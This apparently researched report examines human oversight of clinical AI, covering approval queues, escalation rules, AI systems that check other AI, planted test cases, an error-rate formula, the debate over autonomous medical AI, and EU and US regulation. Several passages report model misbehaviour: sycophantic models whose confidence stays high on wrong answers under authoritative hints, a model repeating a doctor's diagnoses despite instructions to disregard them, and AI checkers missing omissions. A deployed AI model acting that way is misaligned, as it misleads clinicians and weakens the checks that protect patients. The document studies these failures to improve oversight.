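Explanations seem to work best when they make checking quick. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For lisinopril, a link to the latest potassium result makes checking quick, whereas a doctor given a paragraph on why the patient is suitable would still have to open the record to verify it.

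In Spitzer's study, step-by-step reasoning was about 126 words longer than the diagnosis alone, which adds roughly half a minute of reading. That would lengthen a three-minute review by a sixth. A supervisor monitoring live can seldom spare half a minute while a patient is receiving a wrong dose intravenously, so long explanations mainly suit approval before action.

### Committing to a view before seeing the AI's

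If seeing the AI's answer early distorts a clinician's reasoning, the clinician could decide first and look at the answer afterwards. Designers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

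The approach does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, participants who had already given their own answer still switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared seeing the AI's analysis before and after making a diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources, pasted them into the AI and then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the AI could compare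 the two sets of answers and criticise each diagnosis.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before assessing the case and 82% when they saw it afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw it afterward had first scored 75% on their own. Some of their improvement may have come from taking another look at the case.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care. They also took slightly less time, 631 seconds per case compared with 688. The gap became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, all from the group that answered first.

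Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's analysis therefore brought no overall benefit in this trial. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and it was usually right, so being influenced by it early would mostly help. The trial can't show whether physicians would catch more wrong recommendations by answering first or by seeing the AI's analysis first. The AI did sometimes make decisions worse. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after they saw its analysis and rose in 52.

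The doctor's answers also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, despite instructions to disregard them, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who gets the same diagnosis back may take it as independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. A clinic can avoid this by having the AI complete and store its answer before receiving the doctor's.

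Having the doctor answer before seeing the AI's output matters mainly for approval, because a live system acts before the supervisor can form a view. Answering first added about a minute to an eleven-minute case in the trial, but it would add proportionally more time to a prescription renewal. A doctor who works out the whole prescription before seeing the draft saves almost no time by having the draft. The clinic could require this step only for high-risk cases or, before showing the draft, ask the doctor only whether to renew.

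### Letting the system choose the cases

Escalation reduces the number of cases a person has to check. A case can be escalated when the system's confidence is low (an uncertainty rule) or when the case has dangerous features (a risk rule).

Uncertainty rules don't escalate confident errors. If the system misreads a potassium result of 6.1 as 4.1, it may rate the renewal as safe with high confidence. A risk rule will also fail if it uses the misread number, so it should take the result directly from the laboratory.

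A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested models on cases with misleading hints. When the hints seemed to come from an authority, the models' stated confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

Suppose the clinic with 1,000 renewals a week escalates only the 100 the system is least confident about, and these include six of the ten wrong ones. Review time falls from 50 hours to five, but the other four wrong renewals go out without review. If doctors still miss 67% of the errors they review, about eight wrong prescriptions reach pharmacies, compared with 6.7 when they review everything. To match full approval, they would have to miss no more than 45% of the escalated errors. They might manage that with fewer cases and more time for each.

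The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

The arrangement cut the reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 29% more cancers without an increase in false positives, and that 12% fewer cancers were discovered in the years afterwards. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so these results can't all be attributed to the sorting rule.

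A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a bolder rule, under which no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. The researchers applied both this strategy and standard double reading to mammograms from 31,301 women. With the AI strategy, radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower, and detection was 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But the strategy also led to 14.8% more recalls for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit.

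Sorting examinations by AI result can also change how carefully people read them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software used in Germany with a separate list of examinations that the AI had labelled normal, which radiologists could read quickly one after another. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest. A cancer that the AI had wrongly labelled normal might therefore get a quicker look than it would in an unsorted list.

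Handing a case to a clinician can affect their judgment even when the system escalates the right cases. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases like those in the 457-clinician study and asked them to choose treatments. The AI gave a separate prediction for each of the three possible causes. In one group, it withheld predictions likely to mislead and showed the message "the model defers to you".

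| For conditions where the AI was likely to mislead | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left out more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The test also favoured escalation, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would have to estimate which ones were wrong.

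Most of the rise in missed treatments came from clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with two points higher for experienced users. The study was not designed to compare these groups, but a clinic could reasonably let reviewers practise with deferred cases before handling real ones.

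Escalation rules can combine the two modes of oversight by having doctors approve the escalated cases while a supervisor monitors the rest. This saves time only if the clinic accepts less checking of the cases that are not escalated.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Another model can look for mistakes that the first system did not flag as doubtful. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) assigns language models the roles of nurse, physician and specialist in three tiers. Each model gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. A higher tier can accept the case or send it back, and some cases go to a human clinician.

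The models often flagged cases for human review even when their confidence was above 90%, because they rated the risk as high or critical. This helps with confident errors, but only if at least one model detects the danger.

The tiered system that Kim and colleagues tested beat the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. On medical triage, it scored 62.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods. Removing the first tier reduced safety most, probably because a case that the first tier wrongly clears may never reach the other tiers. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The system would probably score higher with newer models. Kim and colleagues did not test it on patient care.

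*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes that a clinical model assess its own uncertainty, the clinical context and any ethical problems before deciding whether to call a person. The design has not been tested clinically.

AI checkers are better at assessing what a text contains than at detecting what it leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best checkers of clinical notes found only 24.6% to 36.9% of planted omissions. The paper cites a study in which physicians who reviewed notes without the source document found a quarter to a third of omissions. A clinic that uses both an AI checker and a physician who lacks the source document may still miss many omissions.

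Using several different models helps with other errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would matter in a clinic because a person has to check each one.

AI checkers can hold a draft before approval, and can alert the supervisor or pause the system during live monitoring. They take little clinician time until they flag something, but a supervisor who gets many false flags will face the same problem as a nurse whose sepsis alarm often goes off falsely.

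### Planted test cases

A clinic usually learns about the errors its reviewers catch, but not about most of those they miss. It can plant known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers miss. For example, a pharmacist could copy a correct lisinopril renewal, change the potassium result on the copy to a dangerous level, and put the copy in a doctor's queue.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a similar procedure for testing AI judgment in science. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known error. According to the paper, the method would need validation with clinical cases and clinical judges before use in patient care.

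If the clinic plants ten such cases a week, its doctors spend about 30 minutes reviewing them, and someone else needs time to prepare them. After ten weeks, a catch rate of 70 out of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With three doctors, each would have seen only about 33 cases, so the margin for each would be about 16 points. The clinic would therefore need much longer to rank its doctors fairly than to learn how well they perform as a group.

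Planted errors may also be too easy. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an AI checker looking for wrong statements scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed but 0.827 on errors physicians curated. A clinic should therefore base its test cases on mistakes its own system has made.

If staff test a doctor by planting an incorrect prescription, the software must stop it from reaching the pharmacy even if the doctor approves it. The software should then show the doctor the error, since feedback on missed signals improved performance in Mackworth's experiments. For live monitoring, staff can use simulated sessions to measure how long a supervisor takes to notice a problem and intervene, but they should never plant an error in a device that is treating a patient.

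### Audits of edits and refusals

Auditing existing records takes less of the reviewers' time. The software can count how often each doctor edits or refuses a proposal. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend tracking override rates, verification time and how often clinicians agree with wrong advice. If the results show unsafe reliance, they suggest redesigning the workflow, restricting the system's use and testing it again.

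An edit or refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. If an AI system is wrong about 10 of 1,000 renewals, a doctor who refuses 10 may have caught every error, or may have refused 10 correct renewals and approved all 10 wrong ones. A low rate can also mean that the screen makes corrections difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

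To find out whether the decisions were right, a second doctor has to review a sample of approvals and refusals without seeing the first doctor's decisions. Rechecking 50 approvals a week would take two and a half hours. At the error and miss rates used above, the second doctor would find a missed error about once every three weeks. Planted cases measure the catch rate much faster, but rechecking real approvals can uncover kinds of mistakes nobody thought to plant.

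No clinical trials have shown that planted test cases or reviewer audits make patients safer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe their proposed controls as testable safeguards, not a validated safety standard. A trial could randomly assign clinics to use planted cases with feedback or to continue as before. Independent doctors would then count the serious errors that remained in real prescriptions.

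## Whether a human check improves on AI alone

A doctor who reviews an AI system's work can stop a wrong prescription, but can also refuse or change a right one. Whether the check makes care safer depends on how often each happens and how often the system is wrong.

### The error rate after review

Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs. Then:

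*error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f*

The first part counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors the reviewer adds. In Biro's simulated inbox, physicians caught about 33% of the planted errors. The table uses that figure and the assumption that reviewers introduce errors into 2% of correct outputs.

| System's error rate | Wrong before review, per 10,000 | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
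|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 330 | 180 | 850 (8.5%) |
| 5% | 500 | 165 | 190 | 525 (5.3%) |
| 2% | 200 | 66 | 196 | 330 (3.3%) |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows, but review helps only in the first. Review breaks even when *e* = *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), which is 5.7% here. For review to help a system that is wrong 2% of the time, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one in 150 correct outputs.

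Human review can also make a poor system worse. In the experiment with surgeons, about 31% of the AI's suggestions about where to cut were wrong, but the surgeons who reviewed the suggestions made the wrong decision about 35% of the time.

The rates *c* and *f* will probably change as a system improves, so the table is not a forecast. If a doctor signs everything, both rates are zero, and review wastes time without changing the error rate. If doctors challenge a better system less often, both rates will fall, and review will help only if *f* falls far enough relative to *c*.

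The formula also applies to live monitoring, where *f* is the share of correct actions that the supervisor stops or alters. *f* is probably lower there than in approval before action, because a supervisor has to interrupt something already under way, while a reviewer is given editable text and invited to change it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights every error equally. In the last row of the table, review corrects 66 errors and adds 196, but it still reduces total harm if the corrected errors are on average more than three times as harmful as the added ones. This could well be true for prescription renewals. Stopping a renewal because of dangerously high potassium may save the patient's life, while a patient who is refused one without good reason may only have to make a phone call.

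However, reviewers may be worst at catching the errors that matter most. *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* examined whether people's trust in AI answers matched the answers' quality. People erred mainly by accepting too much, and misplaced trust was nearly three times as common on the five most safety-critical measures.

Waiting for a doctor can do harm too. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it in the usual way. An error rate would not include those extra six weeks at the wrong dose. The trial compared two whole services, however, so it can't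 show how much of the gap came from waiting for a doctor's decision.

The formula also works only if someone knows which outputs are wrong. Suppose the lisinopril patient has developed a dry cough, a known side effect of the drug, and has told nobody. Every value in the record supports renewal, so a test based on the record would count the renewal as correct, but a doctor who saw the patient might hear the cough. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), a physician named Schwamm says that a chatbot can use only the data it is given about a patient and can't extract that information itself.

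This is a good argument for having doctors see patients, but it only weakly supports an approval queue, where the doctor has the same record as the system. An AI system that interviews patients, as AMIE does, could also ask about a cough.

### The case that doctors will make AI worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI. They limit the claim to five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect people "in (or on) the loop" to worsen AI's results, so their argument covers both approval and live monitoring.

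Three of the four have business interests in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The fourth, Baker-Butler, is a research fellow at the same university. These interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence for the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

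In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gave the example of AI that is right 99.9% of the time. It would be wrong in ten of every 10,000 outputs. If a doctor caught all ten errors but wrongly changed more than ten of the 9,990 correct outputs, the review would add more errors than it removed. If the doctor caught only a third of the errors, wrongly changing four correct outputs would be enough to do so.

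The essay gives two reasons why doctors would hinder the AI. The first is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is deskilling, for which the colonoscopy evidence is weak.

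The same doctors can show both algorithm aversion, which raises *f*, and automation bias, which lowers *c*. The surgeons accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected almost a quarter of the right ones.

Emanuel and his co-authors cite plenty of evidence that AI outperforms doctors on test cases. Across 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated AMIE's questioning about patients' complaints favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors' questioning. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, although the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

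None of these comparisons measured what happens when a doctor checks the AI's answer. Someone who would do worse than the AI when working alone can still be a useful checker. For example, a pharmacist who could never have made a rare diagnosis can see that a dose is ten times too high.

The essay also draws a parallel with chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while even a good medical record leaves out much of what is happening to the patient.

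### The case that review shifts responsibility to doctors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt human review for a different reason. They argue in *The BMJ* that putting a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. The arrangement is meant to keep patients safe while letting developers deploy systems quickly. It depends on what they call a fragile assumption, that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably find errors in complex software.

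Emanuel's example is mainly about doctors making correct AI outputs worse, while the *BMJ* argument is about doctors missing incorrect ones. If reviewers perform as in the table, a developer who releases a system with a 10% error rate and relies on doctors to catch the errors ends up with an error rate of 8.5%. Halving the system's own error rate would reduce it to 5% without any review. A regulator that treats the doctor's signature as the safeguard gives the developer less reason to reduce the system's errors.

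In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight is more symbolic than protective because time pressure and automation bias often reduce it to cursory approval. The law professor W. Nicholson Price similarly argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. While clinicians remain in the loop, he wants them to have limited, clearly defined checking duties and proper training.

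In the long run, Price would prefer systems that work safely without constant oversight by clinicians, partly because they could bring care to places with few doctors. His conclusion is close to that of the *JAMA* essay, although he argues from the weakness of the human check rather than the superiority of AI.

### The case that AI should support doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which presents AI as an aid to doctors. The American College of Physicians says AI should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decisions. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied to the *JAMA* essay by saying he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine.

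The AMA's framework for doctors' role, published in the same week as the essay, says that physicians have to weigh competing risks and make decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Some decisions therefore have no single correct answer to compare with the AI's. An 85-year-old who keeps getting dizzy may reasonably prefer a higher blood pressure to a higher risk of falling. This is a reason for someone to talk to the patient, but it doesn't show that a doctor should approve each routine renewal. The AMA also has an interest here, since it represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

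Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a more mixed position. According to the *JAMA* essay, his book *A Giant Leap* predicts that AI-aided doctors will provide the highest tier of care and AI alone will provide the "economy class". In Health Populi's *Dr Wachter bets on a giant leap for AI in health care* (2026), he says he is rooting for the humans and expects patients with serious or complex illness to value a doctor. But he asks why someone should have to see a doctor if AI can safely diagnose and treat high blood pressure, high cholesterol or a urinary tract infection.

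Wachter's main reason is a shortage of doctors. He cites a study estimating that a primary care doctor would need about 27 hours a day to provide all the recommended care and complete the paperwork. If the practical alternative to an unchecked AI is a month's wait for an appointment, a small rise in errors might be worth accepting. He also says that nobody yet knows whether a human in the loop makes the pair perform worse. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Wachter has since joined Emanuel in proposing a licensing system for autonomous clinical AI, so the two disagree less than the essay suggests.

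### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

Much of the evidence for the essay's claim about human checks comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Only some were in medicine. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

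Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered its results by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the hotel reviews, and with the AI's help they scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help.

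The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. By the formula, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds and changed at least 5% of its correct answers on the hotel reviews to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Combining people and AI led to losses on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it led to a small average gain that could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Results varied widely, and the experiments predate current AI models.

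*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, also found that AI helps clinicians, but that a clinician using AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones did.

Several medical studies with all three arms fit this pattern. Everett and colleagues' AI scored 90% on its own, which was higher than either group of physicians scored with its help, though not significantly. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, which used only five cases, physicians with AI scored almost the same as AI alone.

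Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, found the opposite for writing. They randomly assigned physicians in a Kyoto eye department to write discharge documents for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Seventeen physicians completed the task. Specialists who didn't know each document's source then scored the documents, including the unedited AI drafts, out of ten. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care.

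| Task, all simulated | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of written cases | 90% | 75% | 82–85% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine cases, total score | 33.8 | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| Discharge summaries, out of 10 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Discharge referrals, out of 10 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| End-of-life explanations, share rated 4 or higher | 53% | 65% | 85% |

In the first two rows, AI did better than clinicians, and involving a clinician did not improve on AI alone. In the last three, clinicians did at least as well as the AI, and their edits produced the best text. These results support the *JAMA* essay's rule about who should work alone, but the rule favoured human review for the documents in the last three rows.

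The writing results may not hold for newer models. The Kyoto system used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for speed. A current model might write better drafts than the physicians could, and their edits might then improve the drafts less or make them worse. The results are also less certain because only one specialist scored each document.

### Errors removed from draft notes

Human review also removes errors from real records. In the speech-recognition study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, it cut clinically significant errors by about 88%. The drafts were so poor that a reviewer would have had to introduce errors into a great many good notes to cancel the benefit.

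Notes drafted by language models contain fewer errors, but they are long. O'Kane and colleagues report rates suggesting that 1.47% of sentences in AI-drafted notes contain invented information, and that 44% of those could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, there would be about one serious invention for every three 50-sentence notes. Many notes would therefore need a correction even though nearly every sentence was right. A doctor who changes only the wrong sentences has few chances to add an error.

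*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 encounters. Clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and seldom changed the style (7.2%). The study doesn't show that these changes were right. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also made edits because of billing and legal scrutiny, so an edited sentence was not necessarily wrong. In the guardrailed AMIE study, reviewers' edits worsened diagnostic quality more often than they improved it.

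The emergency doctors who edited children's discharge drafts corrected 55% of the errors counted in them. If they also introduced errors into 2% of the correct items, review would reduce the total number of errors at any initial error rate above about 3.5%.

### The cardiology trial

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE on the records of 107 real patients referred to a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. The cardiologist with AMIE could read its full assessment and question it by chat. Heart specialists then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had used AMIE.

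The specialists preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones, and missing content in 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unassisted ones. This is good evidence that AMIE helped cardiologists, but the trial had no arm in which specialists scored AMIE's assessments alone, so it can't show whether the cardiologists improved on them.

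O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually identify its *hallucinations*, or made-up statements. The general cardiologists reported a probably significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases (seven patients), but that figure includes only the hallucinations they noticed. To calculate the share they caught, someone else would have had to review AMIE's original assessments and count every hallucination.

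The count may also include statements that were not hallucinations, because some of the reports concerned diagnoses that contradicted the cardiologist's opinion, and some of those diagnoses may have been correct. When a cardiologist challenged AMIE about an abnormality it had hallucinated in a heart scan, its response acknowledged the mistake. That is useful, but a model that changes its answer when challenged might also change a correct one.

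A human check can catch errors that AI makes because it lacks information. In one case, AMIE wrongly flagged an error in one of two scans because they gave different figures for how well a patient's heart was pumping. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both scans were right, because the patient had been treated between them. AMIE didn't have the dates. A hospital could prevent this error by giving the system the dates, and would then no longer need a doctor to catch it.

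The records were real, but the assessments did not affect anyone's care, and the cardiologists could not take a history or examine the patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues say it is premature to deploy such models autonomously. Their version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed, so its 6.5% hallucination rate is a poor guide to the rate in a current system.

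### How little of this comes from patient care

Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies behind the *JAMA* essay did not test real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". Emanuel and his co-authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Simulations probably favour AI alone, because the written case contains everything needed to solve it and the doctor has no patient to examine.

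Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that doing better at a measurable step does not always make patients healthier. He points to the Kenyan trial, in which AI advice improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure. The same objection applies to claims that human review helps, since the studies of edited notes measured the quality of the text. The Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it did not test AI working alone.

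The Spanish breast screening trial came closer, because no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI had classed as low-risk, but it compared this approach with ordinary human reading. To measure what a human check adds, researchers would need a third group in which a radiologist also reviewed the low-risk mammograms with the AI's result on the screen.

Emanuel says that such studies are scarce because the rules on approval, liability and payment for AI working alone don't yet exist. The Regulatory Review reports that Price wants the US Food and Drug Administration to have developers test their systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. Those tests would measure *e*, the error rate without a doctor, which a hospital needs to tell whether a doctor's check helps.

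## What regulators require, and how Utah relaxes approval in stages

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that a clinician must approve everything a clinical AI system does. EU law requires that competent people be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it. US federal law is more lenient with software whose reasoning a professional can check, while the states decide who may prescribe. Utah has waived some of its own rules so that AI can renew prescriptions, at first with a physician approving every case.

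### The EU AI Act

Most clinical AI, such as diagnostic imaging software and decision support, falls into the AI Act's high-risk category. Under Article 14, the developer has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, and it must enable the people in charge to do five things. For lisinopril renewals, they might look like this:

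| What the person must be able to do | Reviewer approving each renewal | Supervisor watching renewals go out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | Knows that it can't see hospital blood tests | Notices that it has suddenly stopped escalating cases |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Checks the potassium result even after 300 correct renewals | Keeps looking at a system that is rarely wrong |
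| Interpret the output correctly | Knows what a "low risk" label covers | Knows what each alert means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Refuses or edits the renewal | Cancels it before the patient collects the tablets |
| Stop the system safely | Closes the queue and has staff prepare renewals by hand | Halts all renewals and hands them to staff |

A hospital could meet these requirements in either mode. Article 14 requires human confirmation only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. In general, nobody may act on such a match until at least two people have separately verified it. The article has no equivalent rule for medicine.

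Article 14 also concerns what people are able to do, but it sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The physicians in Biro's simulated inbox could correct every wrong draft, yet they missed two-thirds of the errors.

Article 26 of *The EU AI Act* requires the hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The article doesn't mention time, but a hospital that allows a doctor eighteen seconds per renewal could hardly claim to provide that support. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey for the European Commission, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

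The hospital must also follow the developer's instructions for use, which can make approval compulsory. If the instructions for a renewal system require a doctor to authorise each prescription, a hospital that lets the system run by itself breaches Article 26, even though the Act itself doesn't require approval. EU data protection law can have a similar effect. Unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, it restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, which could include refusing someone's medication.

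*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of AI covers both agents that need confirmation for every action and fully autonomous ones. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not yet published guidance on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A hospital that relaxes approval because a system has performed well therefore needs to know when the system has changed.

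*The EU AI Act*, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the general start date for its high-risk rules and 2 August 2027 as the date for medical devices that need outside certification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the rules for these devices to August 2028 at the latest. Which date applies to a hospital depends on whether that postponement has become law.

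### US federal rules and the professional bodies

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, and the states license the people who practise medicine. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must be meant for health professionals and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to add that it would not enforce the device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

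This exemption favours approval before action because it depends on a professional making the decision. A program that shows a doctor the potassium result and suggests renewing lisinopril may qualify, but one that sends the prescription itself can't, since no professional reviews its reasoning first. Federal rules still allow devices to act without approval of each action. The Omnipod 5 insulin system does this, but FDA first reviewed evidence that it was safe.

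It is unclear whether FDA will apply these rules to chatbots that prescribe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes FDA's approach as hands-off and reports that, according to an agency spokesperson, FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought FDA's permission. A state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, so a company with Utah's permission could still be breaking federal law.

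The professional bodies want stricter rules. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. Under its framework for agentic AI, published in October, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). In December the Federation of State Medical Boards recommended tighter oversight and accountability for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The federation's recommendations have no force until state boards adopt them.

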